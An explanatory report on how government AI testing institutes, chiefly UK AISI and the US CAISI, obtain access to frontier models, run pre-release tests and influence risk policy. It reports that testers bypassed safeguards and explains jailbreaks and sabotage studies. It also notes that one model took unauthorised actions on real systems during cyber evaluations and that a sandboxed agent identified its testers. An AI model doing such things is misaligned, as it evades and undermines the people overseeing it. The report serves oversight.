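# How government AI testing institutes learn about frontier models and shape risk frameworks

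## What the institutes are and why governments set them up

Government AI testing institutes are public bodies that examine the most capable AI models for serious dangers, such as help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons. The two best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and a US center within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. Both date from November 2023 and have since changed their names. Their staff study frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time), often before the public can use them. The institutes supply evidence for other people's decisions and cannot approve or ban a model themselves.

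### The problem of checking

A company that trains a frontier model can experiment on it for months before anyone outside sees it. Its engineers know what went into the training, what the model did in internal tests and how well its protections held. A government without its own testers must rely on the company to tell it whether the model could help somebody make a nerve agent. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a founding policy paper from the UK government, said that most tests of advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, without a common standard, and that governments could not verify the results. It also said that competition law and intellectual property concerns limited what the companies could tell one another.

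Any independent tester, such as a university, could avoid a company's conflict of interest. The case for a state tester is that judging whether a model's answer about a pathogen or a computer network is dangerous requires knowing what attackers can already do and where they get stuck, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. The UK government therefore argued that only governments could run tests on national security. An institute still solves the problem only partly, because it depends on developers for access, usually through voluntary agreements.

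Early British work suggested that the risks of AI models were worth checking. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as UK AISI then called itself, described experiments from the weeks around its launch. Testers working with the company Faculty AI got past a language model's protections immediately with simple prompts, and in a couple of hours with more elaborate methods. In-house researchers asked a series of models 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. A comparison with web search was less alarming, because search and models often gave users much the same information. A model could sometimes coach a user through a difficulty, but its frequent errors could also set a novice back. None of this was strong evidence about real attacks, and part of the cyber work relied on experts' judgement, with no comparison group of people working without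 a model.

### From a test to a decision

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, will do or can be made to do. It may be a set of questions that a computer marks, a week in which specialists try to misuse the model, or an experiment that compares people using the model with people using only a search engine. A pre-deployment test is an evaluation done before release. Some evaluations test the model's abilities, and others test its safeguards, which are the training, filters and account controls meant to stop it from helping users cause harm. The distinction matters because a model may have a dangerous ability that users cannot reach unless its safeguards fail.

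A test score means little until someone has decided what level of ability would count as dangerous. A capability threshold is a level of ability that calls for stated precautions once a model reaches it. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, explains how its staff hoped to build such thresholds, work they had only begun. They would start with a pathway to harm, such as an inexperienced person attacking a company's network, then identify which model abilities would remove the obstacles on that pathway and design evaluations for those abilities. The prompts should imitate a novice, since an expert would ask better questions. The tasks should cover several kinds of cyber work, because the institute had found that a model weak in one kind could be strong in another. The evaluators would also decide in advance which results would put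 a model over the threshold.

A risk framework is a document that states which risks a developer or government tracks, what level counts as dangerous and what must happen when a risk reaches that level, which might be stronger safeguards or a delayed release. Many developers' frameworks follow from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 AI companies committed to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. *Our First Year*, an account by UK AISI's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, counts those commitments as part of the institute's international work.

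### Two institutes and five names

According to Civil Service World's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, the British institute grew out of a smaller team, the AI Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government created in April 2023. The government appointed Ian Hogarth as its chair in June and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. On 2 November, at the end of an international summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute as its permanent successor, with Hogarth still as chair. LBC's *AI Safety Institute will make UK a ‘global hub’, Rishi Sunak says* (2023) reported that Sunak also announced an agreement for the institute to test leading companies' new models before their public launch.

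The Biden administration had announced a US AI Safety Institute one day earlier. It placed the institute within NIST, so the American testers worked alongside people who write technical standards from the start, while their British counterparts worked inside a ministry. The US institute's original remit was broad. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a law firm's summary, lists standards for testing models alongside work on authenticating AI-generated content, privacy and algorithmic discrimination. To assess dangers that require secret knowledge, the institute later formed a taskforce with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* notes that the group was still growing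 in May 2026.

Britain was the first to rename its institute, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, replaced "Safety" with "Security" at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". The release also announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of a House of Commons committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that other programs in the department would deal with bias. The institute gained a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and was told to test both open and closed models, wherever they came from.

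The institute dropped its work on discrimination but kept most of its other research. Bias had been a small but real part of the work. In one experiment, the institute's researchers described teenagers to a language model and asked it for career advice. For a teenager with affluent parents and interests in French and history, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time, compared with 13% when the parents were less affluent. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on technology and society, and others in the field were alarmed. Hogarth replied in effect that the focus had been on security from the beginning. The 2024 agenda mostly supports this, since chemical, biological and cyber misuse already came first. Kyle's letter also kept the possibility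 that models themselves could become a source of danger, as well as the people who misuse them. Research on society continued too, and the AI Security Institute's home page still features a large study of how AI models persuade people.

The American change of June 2025 went further in tone. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Announcing the change in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The revised list of tasks dropped discrimination and content authentication, and added assessments of foreign models, including searches for hidden "backdoors", and a duty to guard American technology against burdensome regulation abroad. The center kept its voluntary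 agreements with developers and its tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

Commentators at the time disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard Kennedy School, saw a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the same core mission under a new name (statement in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carson's view was more accurate about testing models for dangerous abilities, but the wider programme of 2023 had ended.

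On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the government, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. CAISI was therefore renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Agencies have followed the order unevenly, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The center's official list of tasks, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, is almost word for word the list of June 2025 with "SI" in place of "AI". This report uses the name CAISI for every period because most of the center's published evaluations carry it.

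A change in who directs the center may matter more than its new name. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had already invited to help manage the center. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the center had stopped publishing its research. Critics feared that politics could alter or mute its findings, while others expected the center to gain influence and perhaps money. These accounts rest largely on unnamed officials, and CAISI formally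 remains part of NIST. If its results stay unpublished, outsiders will have to trust the government's claims, as they once had to trust the company's.

### Counterparts abroad

Other governments followed with quite different kinds of bodies. This report uses their original names. The European Commission created the EU AI Office in 2024 to oversee the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so it is part of a regulator as well as a center of expertise. Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 at the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. Singapore gave the role to a research center at Nanyang Technological University that year, and South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 at a state-funded electronics research institute.

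Canada set up an institute in its federal industry department, also in November 2024. It is also abbreviated CAISI, but in this report CAISI always means the American center. Australia announced an AI Safety Institute for its industry department in November 2025. France and India linked existing organisations instead. The French institute, INESIA, dates from January 2025 and joins the national cyber-security agency, the computing research institute Inria and two other bodies. That same month, India announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute, a network of universities and research partners.

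An international network connects most of the institutes. Ilott and Leung counted ten members in November 2024, a week before the first meeting. The founders included Kenya and Australia, neither of which then had a working institute, but not India. The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, the name under which NIST lists its guidance on measurement. It can help members agree on how to run a test, but it has no authority over any model.

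### Testing, setting standards and permitting release

Different organizations do these jobs for frontier models, but in some industries one agency does several of them. The Associated Press report on CAISI draws a comparison with the car industry, where US government researchers crash vehicles into walls, publish the data and prescribe national safety standards.

UK AISI and CAISI test models, as do the developers and some private evaluators. In the United States, NIST sets standards for how tests and safeguards should work, and CAISI contributes to this work. For example, NIST is taking public comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift, which means how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. CAISI's remit covers voluntary standards, so a company may decline to follow them. UK AISI publishes methods and free testing software and advises on thresholds,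 but it does not write regulation.

In both countries, the developer decides whether to release a model. The UK institute said in its founding paper that it was not responsible for release decisions, and repeated this in 2024, when it called itself a secondary check. Lutnick took a similar position on the American center a week before it was first renamed, saying "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Executive Order 14409 has since introduced a classified cyber threshold for judging models, but it did not make CAISI a licensing body. The European Union comes closest to public control. Developers don't need prior approval from the EU AI Office, but the AI Act as adopted in 2024 allows the Commission, from August 2026, to demand information, evaluate a model and, if necessary, order a company to restrict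 or withdraw it.

UK AISI stayed out of approvals for scientific as well as legal reasons. *Early lessons* judged the science "too nascent" for outside evaluations to serve as certification, meaning a confident assurance that a system is safe. Testers can show that a model is able to carry out a dangerous task by getting it to do so, but if they fail, the model may lack the ability, or they may have chosen the wrong prompts, given it poor tools or run out of time. The institute admitted that it had a long way to go before it could claim to draw out everything a determined attacker might. Results can also go out of date, because a developer may connect a released model to new software or users may find better ways of working with it, and either can add abilities that the model did not show in the test. The institute therefore offered its evaluations as a snapshot, useful for checking a company's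 claims, finding weak safeguards while there was still time to fix them, and warning ministers early.

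## What agreements and laws let the institutes see

Developers usually give the institutes unreleased models under an access agreement, in which the company consents to the tests. The British and American agreements are mostly memoranda of understanding, which record what the parties intend to do without necessarily binding them. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, lets the European Commission demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses.

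### The American agreements

The American center made its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. NIST said at the time that the institute would receive major new models from both companies before and after release. The Trump administration kept the agreements but renegotiated them. In May 2026 a spokesperson said they were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that the new terms followed the administration's priorities.

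On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI's agreements allow it to evaluate models before and after their public release and do other research with the developers. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what a model can do. CAISI may also test in classified facilities, and evaluators from elsewhere in government may take part.

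By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that developers had shared before release. NIST did not name the models or give the share that CAISI tested before release, so outsiders cannot tell whether any major model reached the public without a government test.

Developers can decide whether to act on CAISI's findings, since NIST wrote only of "voluntary product improvements". The announcement does not include the text of the agreements or specify how long before a release the developer must provide a model, whether the developer may withhold one, or whether CAISI may publish a result over the company's objection. Outsiders also cannot tell what the renegotiation changed without the old and new texts.

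The government also had other ways to put pressure on the companies. Axios noted that the May announcement came one day after reports that the White House was considering an executive order on cybersecurity and some form of clearance for new models. In June the government temporarily blocked foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The Department of Commerce had raised concerns that users could get around the models' safeguards, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. To end the restrictions, Anthropic tightened the safeguards and offered the US government expanded early access, according to a summary in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

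Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This suggests that an American developer would think hard before refusing a request for early access, even if its agreement with CAISI allowed it to refuse. It doesn't show that officials forced any developer to sign such an agreement.

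### The British memoranda

The British government has published more of its agreements. Its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) released memoranda with three developers in 2025. The memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding, and they differ considerably in what they offer the institute.

The earliest is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), published on the day the institute changed its name. Most of it concerns public services, scientific research, supply chains and support for start-ups. On testing, the parties agreed only to continue their research collaboration on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. Anthropic did not promise to provide any particular model, or to provide one before release.

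OpenAI committed to even less in July. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides would work together to understand and reduce security risks, and this work "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with UK AISI. The programme would add to an existing partnership, but the memorandum does not give that partnership's terms.

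Google DeepMind made the firmest offer. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), published in December, the company agreed to give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". It also agreed to exchange information on signs of accelerating AI progress, economic effects and emerging security risks. The arrangement runs for 36 months, long enough to cover several generations of models. But the parties did not define "priority" or specify how many days before release the institute should have a model.

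These documents cover commercial matters as well as testing. The Google DeepMind memorandum, for instance, includes a possible "Gemini for Government" service for British departments, so the state may become a customer of the company whose models it examines. DSIT anticipated this problem and included a term under which taking part gives Google neither an advantage nor a disadvantage in government contracts. The term protects procurement but does less to show that testers would feel free to embarrass a partner, although the institute's record of publishing unflattering results about models is some reassurance.

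UK AISI has its own research partnerships alongside the department's memoranda. On the same day in December, it launched one with Google DeepMind, which AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* says extends two years of joint work on testing. In the company's account, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote that Google DeepMind would share proprietary models, data and ideas, and that the two organisations would publish together. Their first subjects included ways of monitoring a model's written reasoning and AI's effect on the economy.

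A partnership with Microsoft followed in May 2026. It covers methods for testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards, as well as research on how conversational systems treat users in sensitive situations. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the same research programme. UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* does not mention access before release, whereas NIST's announcement of Microsoft's American agreement does. A company can therefore partner with both institutes on different terms.

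The British institute's access to models in practice has changed more than the documents suggest. When Rishi Sunak announced in November 2023 that the institute would test leading companies' models before launch, the companies had agreed to the principle but not the details. Politico reported in April 2024, in *Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball*, that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had yet to allow tests before release and that only Google DeepMind had come close. The developers objected mainly to the practicalities, including the prospect of satisfying a different tester in every country, rather than to the value of testing or the institute's competence.

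Access then went well beyond anything in the memoranda. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that by September 2025 Anthropic was giving government researchers systems at several stages of development, configurations unavailable to the public and internal security information. The researchers could also study early safeguards while trying to defeat them, and Anthropic used their findings to change its defences. In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that UK AISI was getting recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026). His list did not include xAI or Meta.

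The memoranda therefore don't reliably show what the institute saw, which may have been more or less than they suggest. Their wording allows for separate binding agreements, which could contain the missing details. But a government that relied only on the published texts would have had little to cite if a company changed its mind.

### Compulsory access in the European Union

The AI Act gives the Commission powers that neither UK AISI nor CAISI has under its agreements. Article 91 allows it to require documents and other information from the provider of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough to show whether the provider is complying with the law, Article 92 allows the EU AI Office to evaluate the model. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. A systemic risk is a danger from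 the most capable models that could spread widely across the EU.

Before access to a model is requested, the AI Office consults a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission then sends the company a request that states the legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code, and it can appoint outside experts to evaluate the model. A company that does not give access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

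Duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make models already on the market comply. It is unclear whether the Commission has used its power under Article 92. It had held that power for only four months by early December 2026, and the Act encourages milder steps first. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with a company before asking for access, and developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply.

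The legal power to compel access does not necessarily get testers a model sooner. Because the Act covers models on the EU market and requires no prior approval, the Commission is better placed to investigate a model already in use than to find weaknesses in time for the developer to fix them before launch. UK AISI had no legal right to see any model, but by mid-2026 it was seeing major models earlier than the European procedure would normally require. The Commission has the advantage in a dispute, because it can demand an answer and penalise a developer that refuses.

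### Access for other national institutes

CAISI and UK AISI have the best-documented access to models before release. The access that developers give institutes in Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and elsewhere is harder to establish. Any of these institutes can test a released model as an ordinary customer would. They can also download open-weight models, whose parameters are public, and examine them at length. Such testing lets them warn about a model already in use, but it comes too late to affect the launch.

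Some institutes can learn from a better-placed partner. Australia and Britain signed a memorandum in May 2026, while Australia was still setting up its institute. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) explains that the two countries aim to share information about emerging capabilities and risks and good practice in testing. This could spare a new institute from repeating work, but the institute would still need the developer to give it access to a model to check a finding, or to test the model in its own language or against its own infrastructure.

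The American and British institutes made a more ambitious arrangement in 2024. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* describes a memorandum under which they would work together on tests, exchange staff and share information, including what each learned about the same models. But in September 2026 the US government asked American companies to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished with them.

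### The dispute over British access in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved organisations only. The model is meant for cyber-security and the life sciences and has looser safeguards than the company's public models. UK AISI did not get to test it before release. The Financial Times first reported this, and Jones described it on 9 September as the first time that Anthropic had bypassed the institute. It was the first time since regular testing began, but Anthropic had also bypassed the institute with its releases in early 2024.

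Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. Its launch announcement described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said the company was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. This restriction explains the lack of British customers better than the lack of a British test. Ticong pointed out that Anthropic had also restricted the earlier Mythos 5 to selected US organisations but had still let UK AISI test it.

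There are at least two possible explanations for the decision on Mythos 5.1. One is pressure from Washington, which later events make plausible. The other is that the British tests had given Anthropic its own reason for caution. A few weeks earlier, UK AISI had reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on real systems during the institute's cyber evaluations, and Anthropic had responded by pausing some outside cyber tests and tightening its controls. Nobody has produced evidence that this pause caused the decision on Mythos 5.1.

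ITPro, citing the Financial Times, reported that British officials privately saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that some people in Britain feared Washington would become the only government reviewing frontier models. In public, the Cabinet Office was conciliatory. It said that UK AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. It also argued that no country could deal with the risks alone. The Astra test shows that, at the start of September, Britain had not lost access across the whole industry.

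With this model, the loss was still serious. Mythos 5.1 shares its underlying model with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic made generally available, so British researchers could learn something from the public version. But Fable 5.1 blocks some of the sensitive cyber and biological work that Mythos 5.1 lets vetted users do. Testers who see only the public version may learn more about how well those blocks hold than about the underlying model's abilities. They also miss the weeks when the developer can still change its safeguards before anyone relies on the product.

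Three more models came out on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI. Two days later, Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises their report. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber-security, made the request. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September.

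A senior US official explained to Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. A model that is good at finding software flaws could expose weaknesses in American networks, so there is some logic in letting their defenders use it first. The official added that these were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

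That last claim is hard to reconcile with the alarm in London, since UK AISI had tested both Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their wider release. But the policy could have already been in place without preventing those tests if US agencies had finished with the models early enough. A rule that the US must test first can act as a ban on British pre-release testing if the American review lasts until the launch, even if nobody intends one.

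Anthropic declined to comment to Politico and OpenAI to Bloomberg, so reports differ on whether the companies were following a request or an instruction. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, treated the September launches as a second setback for UK AISI within a month. Stan cited Politico's more cautious finding that Anthropic "appears to have agreed so far", with Mythos 5.1 as the evidence.

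On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, said American developers could again give UK AISI early access without displeasing the White House. Reuters saw the change as a sign that the US was softening its position on international safety work. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) repeated The Telegraph's explanation that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal behind the scenes. It named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies whose unreleased models Britain would see again. The reports gave no official American reason for the reversal, and neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately answered Reuters' questions.

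*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17 days. That figure matches the time between Politico's report on 24 September and The Telegraph's on 11 October, so it measures how long the restriction was public knowledge. The restriction itself may have lasted longer. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1, the gap was 40 days. Butcher attributes the withholding of Mythos 5.1 to the White House, but Anthropic launched the model more than three weeks before the request became public, and it is not known when officials made the request. It is also unclear whether Britain regained equal access or must still wait for the Americans to finish.

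As far as the published texts show, Anthropic and OpenAI did not break any promise to Britain. Neither memorandum guaranteed a test before release, and neither was legally binding. The arrangement relied on the companies' willingness to cooperate and, as it turned out, on the American government's as well.

### Whether testing should be compulsory

Two months earlier, in July, the British government was still defending its voluntary system. Narayan told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, but that the leading companies were already providing their models. eWeek found no commitment to change the law. The government's argument was reasonable at the time, because a statute would have taken parliamentary effort, and perhaps lost some goodwill, to secure access the institute already had, but it became much weaker in September.

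Ministers have since spoken more sharply about self-regulation, but they have not proposed a general duty to submit models for testing. Butcher reported that Narayan was due to argue in a speech on 12 October that frontier developers could not be left to regulate themselves. The legal changes that accompanied the speech would tighten the rules under which operators of critical infrastructure report security breaches involving AI. A private member's bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, would go much further. It would ban anyone in Britain from building superintelligent AI, and ministers would have to watch for systems that might lead to it and limit them.

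The argument for a legal duty starts from the weakness the dispute exposed, which is that UK AISI cannot compel a company to share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that only legislation could change this. If a developer withdraws for commercial reasons, because it dislikes a finding, or because another government asks it to, the institute has no remedy. A duty would also cover companies that have never volunteered. At present, a developer that cooperates spends staff time on tests and risks an awkward result before launch, while a rival that stays away avoids both.

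Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a broader proposal in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation he called for would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. It would also let the government block a dangerous training run and make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Outside testing would then begin much earlier than release. A model can affect the world before the public sees it, for example by writing the code for its successor, and an institute that receives the model a few weeks before launch would miss that period.

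Amodei's support for a binding testing rule is compatible with his company's keeping Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, though the two may seem inconsistent. A company in a competitive market can want a rule that binds everyone and still decline to act alone, especially when its own government has asked it to hold back. The episode illustrates why institutes can't rely on a developer's support for testing in place of a rule.

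David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. Regulatory capture is regulation that ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. The worry here would be that large companies can pay for assessors and legal teams and withstand a two-month wait, while a smaller rival may not be able to. This drawback is real, and its size depends on which models the law covers. A duty limited to models above a high capability threshold would exempt most small developers, but it could still hurt a newcomer that reached the frontier on a small budget. The objection also applies more strongly to waiting periods and control over training than to a duty to let a public institute run tests.

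A more practical objection is that mandatory testing could slow releases. Between 1 and 22 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI alone launched Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. If a law required a finished government test of each, a small institute could delay products that add little new risk. Parliament could avoid some of this delay by requiring companies to provide access for a fixed period without making release wait for the results. Developers would still make the release decision, as they do now, but could no longer refuse the institute access.

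Legal compulsion could also damage the cooperation that makes the tests useful. Anthropic gave British researchers internal security information and early safeguards as well as a model, and Google DeepMind offered to share data and ideas. A law can require a company to open an interface by a certain date, but it can't as easily make engineers explain an odd result or suggest where a safeguard is likely to be weak. A developer facing penalties might have its lawyers provide only what the statute lists. This concern matters less if voluntary cooperation is insecure anyway, as it appears to be after September. The EU should eventually provide evidence on whether compulsion reduces cooperation, since many of the same companies will be dealing with a voluntary tester in London and a regulator in Brussels.

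Lawmakers drafting the duty would also have to decide whether to cover only the underlying model or to include agents (models that can act through software tools), with their network access and permissions, as eWeek observed. Testing the model alone could miss dangers that appear only when it can log into other systems. But a company may change an agent's tools every week, and a rule that covered each change would be nearly impossible to follow.

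Even a British law might not have prevented the 2026 dispute. Anthropic did not offer Mythos 5.1 to British customers, so a duty attached to products on the British market would not have applied to it. A wider duty could have required the company to hand over the model while the US government asked it to refuse, or even restricted the model's export. Britain could threaten to keep a company's other products out of the country, but that would also hurt British businesses and public services. The EU could make a stronger threat because its market is larger, but it would face the same conflict over a model that an American company sells only in the US. A law would help most when a developer refuses for its own reasons. If the US government prompted the refusal, Britain would still need an understanding with Washington.

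Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather reduce the institute's dependence on early access. They credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities but think it can no longer take privileged access for granted. They want it to support Britain's private testing industry, partly through its free evaluation software, and to lead research on neglected problems such as identifying AI agents and tracing what they do. This work would keep the institute useful during another interruption in access and might give developers more reason to deal with it, but ministers would not learn from it what an unreleased model can do.

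## How a pre-release test is run

In a pre-deployment test, the institute has limited time to find out what the model can do, check its results and report them to the developer, so it does as much of the work as possible before it receives the model. Much of what outsiders know about the procedure dates from 2024, when UK AISI described its practice and published two tests it had run jointly with CAISI.

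### Choosing the model and planning the test

In February 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute wrote that it did not have the capacity to test every model. It chose models by estimating the risk that they had harmful abilities, using clues such as the computing power used in training and how accessible the model would be. By October it was concentrating on models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. The institute acknowledged that this approach could miss other risky systems. A small model with specialised training in biology might be one. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, also focuses on models most likely to be used in high-stakes applications.

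The institute also has to decide when to test. UK AISI would ideally test a model during training, once it outperforms the best earlier model, and again after release whenever new tools, further training or outside discoveries might have made it more capable.

Before the model arrives, UK AISI writes a protocol and a draft of the report. The protocol sets out the pathway to harm, the tasks, the people or models used for comparison, the scoring and the analysis. It also has rules for elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. The draft report contains the kinds of headline claims the staff expect to make. Research directors and outside advisers review both documents, and the institute approves them, before anyone connects to the model.

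Planning the tests in advance, which scientists call preregistration, lets testing start at once and makes it harder for staff to change what counts as a worrying result after seeing the scores. Staff leave the final prompts and settings open because they cannot know in advance how an unfamiliar model will respond. The practice reassures outsiders less than it reassures the institute, because UK AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential, partly so that nobody can prepare a model for the test. Readers therefore cannot compare a published result with the original plan.

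### What each level of access adds

At the weakest level of access, testers use the same public interface as any customer. They can learn what the finished product does for an ordinary user, including what it refuses to do. But if the model refuses to explain an attack on a network, they cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or its safeguards are blocking the answer. In *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post from June 2024, the commentator Zach Stein-Perlman inferred that UK AISI had only shallow access when it tested the first version of that model. He based this on Anthropic's silence, reasoning that the company would have mentioned deeper access.

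Some safeguards are separate filters around the model, and a developer can switch them off for a tester. If a dangerous answer appears only with the filters off, the tester knows that the model can produce it and that the filters were blocking it. By the time of Stein-Perlman's post, Google DeepMind had let some outside testers turn its filters down or off.

Even without filters, a model may refuse requests because it was trained to. A helpful-only model is a version without that training. Testers who have one do not need to spend their limited time on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. When the model fails a task, they have better evidence that it lacks the ability. They can also compare it with the version intended for release to see how much the refusal training achieves.

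Fine-tuning lets testers train the model on their own examples. They may find abilities that prompts alone did not bring out, or that a little extra training removes the model's refusals. These tests matter most when the developer plans to sell fine-tuning to customers, or when the institute worries about an attacker with the money and skill to retrain a stolen model.

Testers can also learn from a model's written reasoning, the long working text that many models produce before their answer. Developers often show customers only a summary of it. With the full text, testers can distinguish a model that had no idea how to proceed from one that had a workable plan but made a small mistake carrying it out. They can also look for test awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it may be in a test. The text is not a complete record of what happens inside the model. For a study of possible sabotage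 published in November 2025, UK AISI had the full reasoning of three Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5.

The developer's internal test results and conversations with its staff help testers check their own work. If the company's engineers got a much higher score on similar tasks, the institute's prompts or tools are probably at fault. The engineers can also explain which techniques suit the model and which safeguards they intend to add before launch. Testers who rely too heavily on this advice may miss the same problems the company missed, so it works best as a supplement to tests the institute designed itself.

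In October 2024, UK AISI asked developers for nearly everything on this scale: a helpful-only model alongside the release version, control over the safeguards, fine-tuning access, internal results and regular technical discussions. The agreements and laws described earlier determine what a developer must provide.

### The security bargain

The more access a tester has, the more a thief could steal from it. An unreleased model is a trade secret, and a helpful-only version could be more useful to a criminal than the public product. UK AISI therefore divides its staff into groups and gives each only the information it needs for its role. It uses a code name for each main AI company and another for each pre-deployment test, so that a stray message is less likely to reveal which model is coming. Security specialists regularly try to break into its systems to find weak points.

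These measures protect the test from people, but it is harder to hide the tester's identity from the model. In April 2026 UK AISI reported an experiment in which it ran OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, inside a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators.

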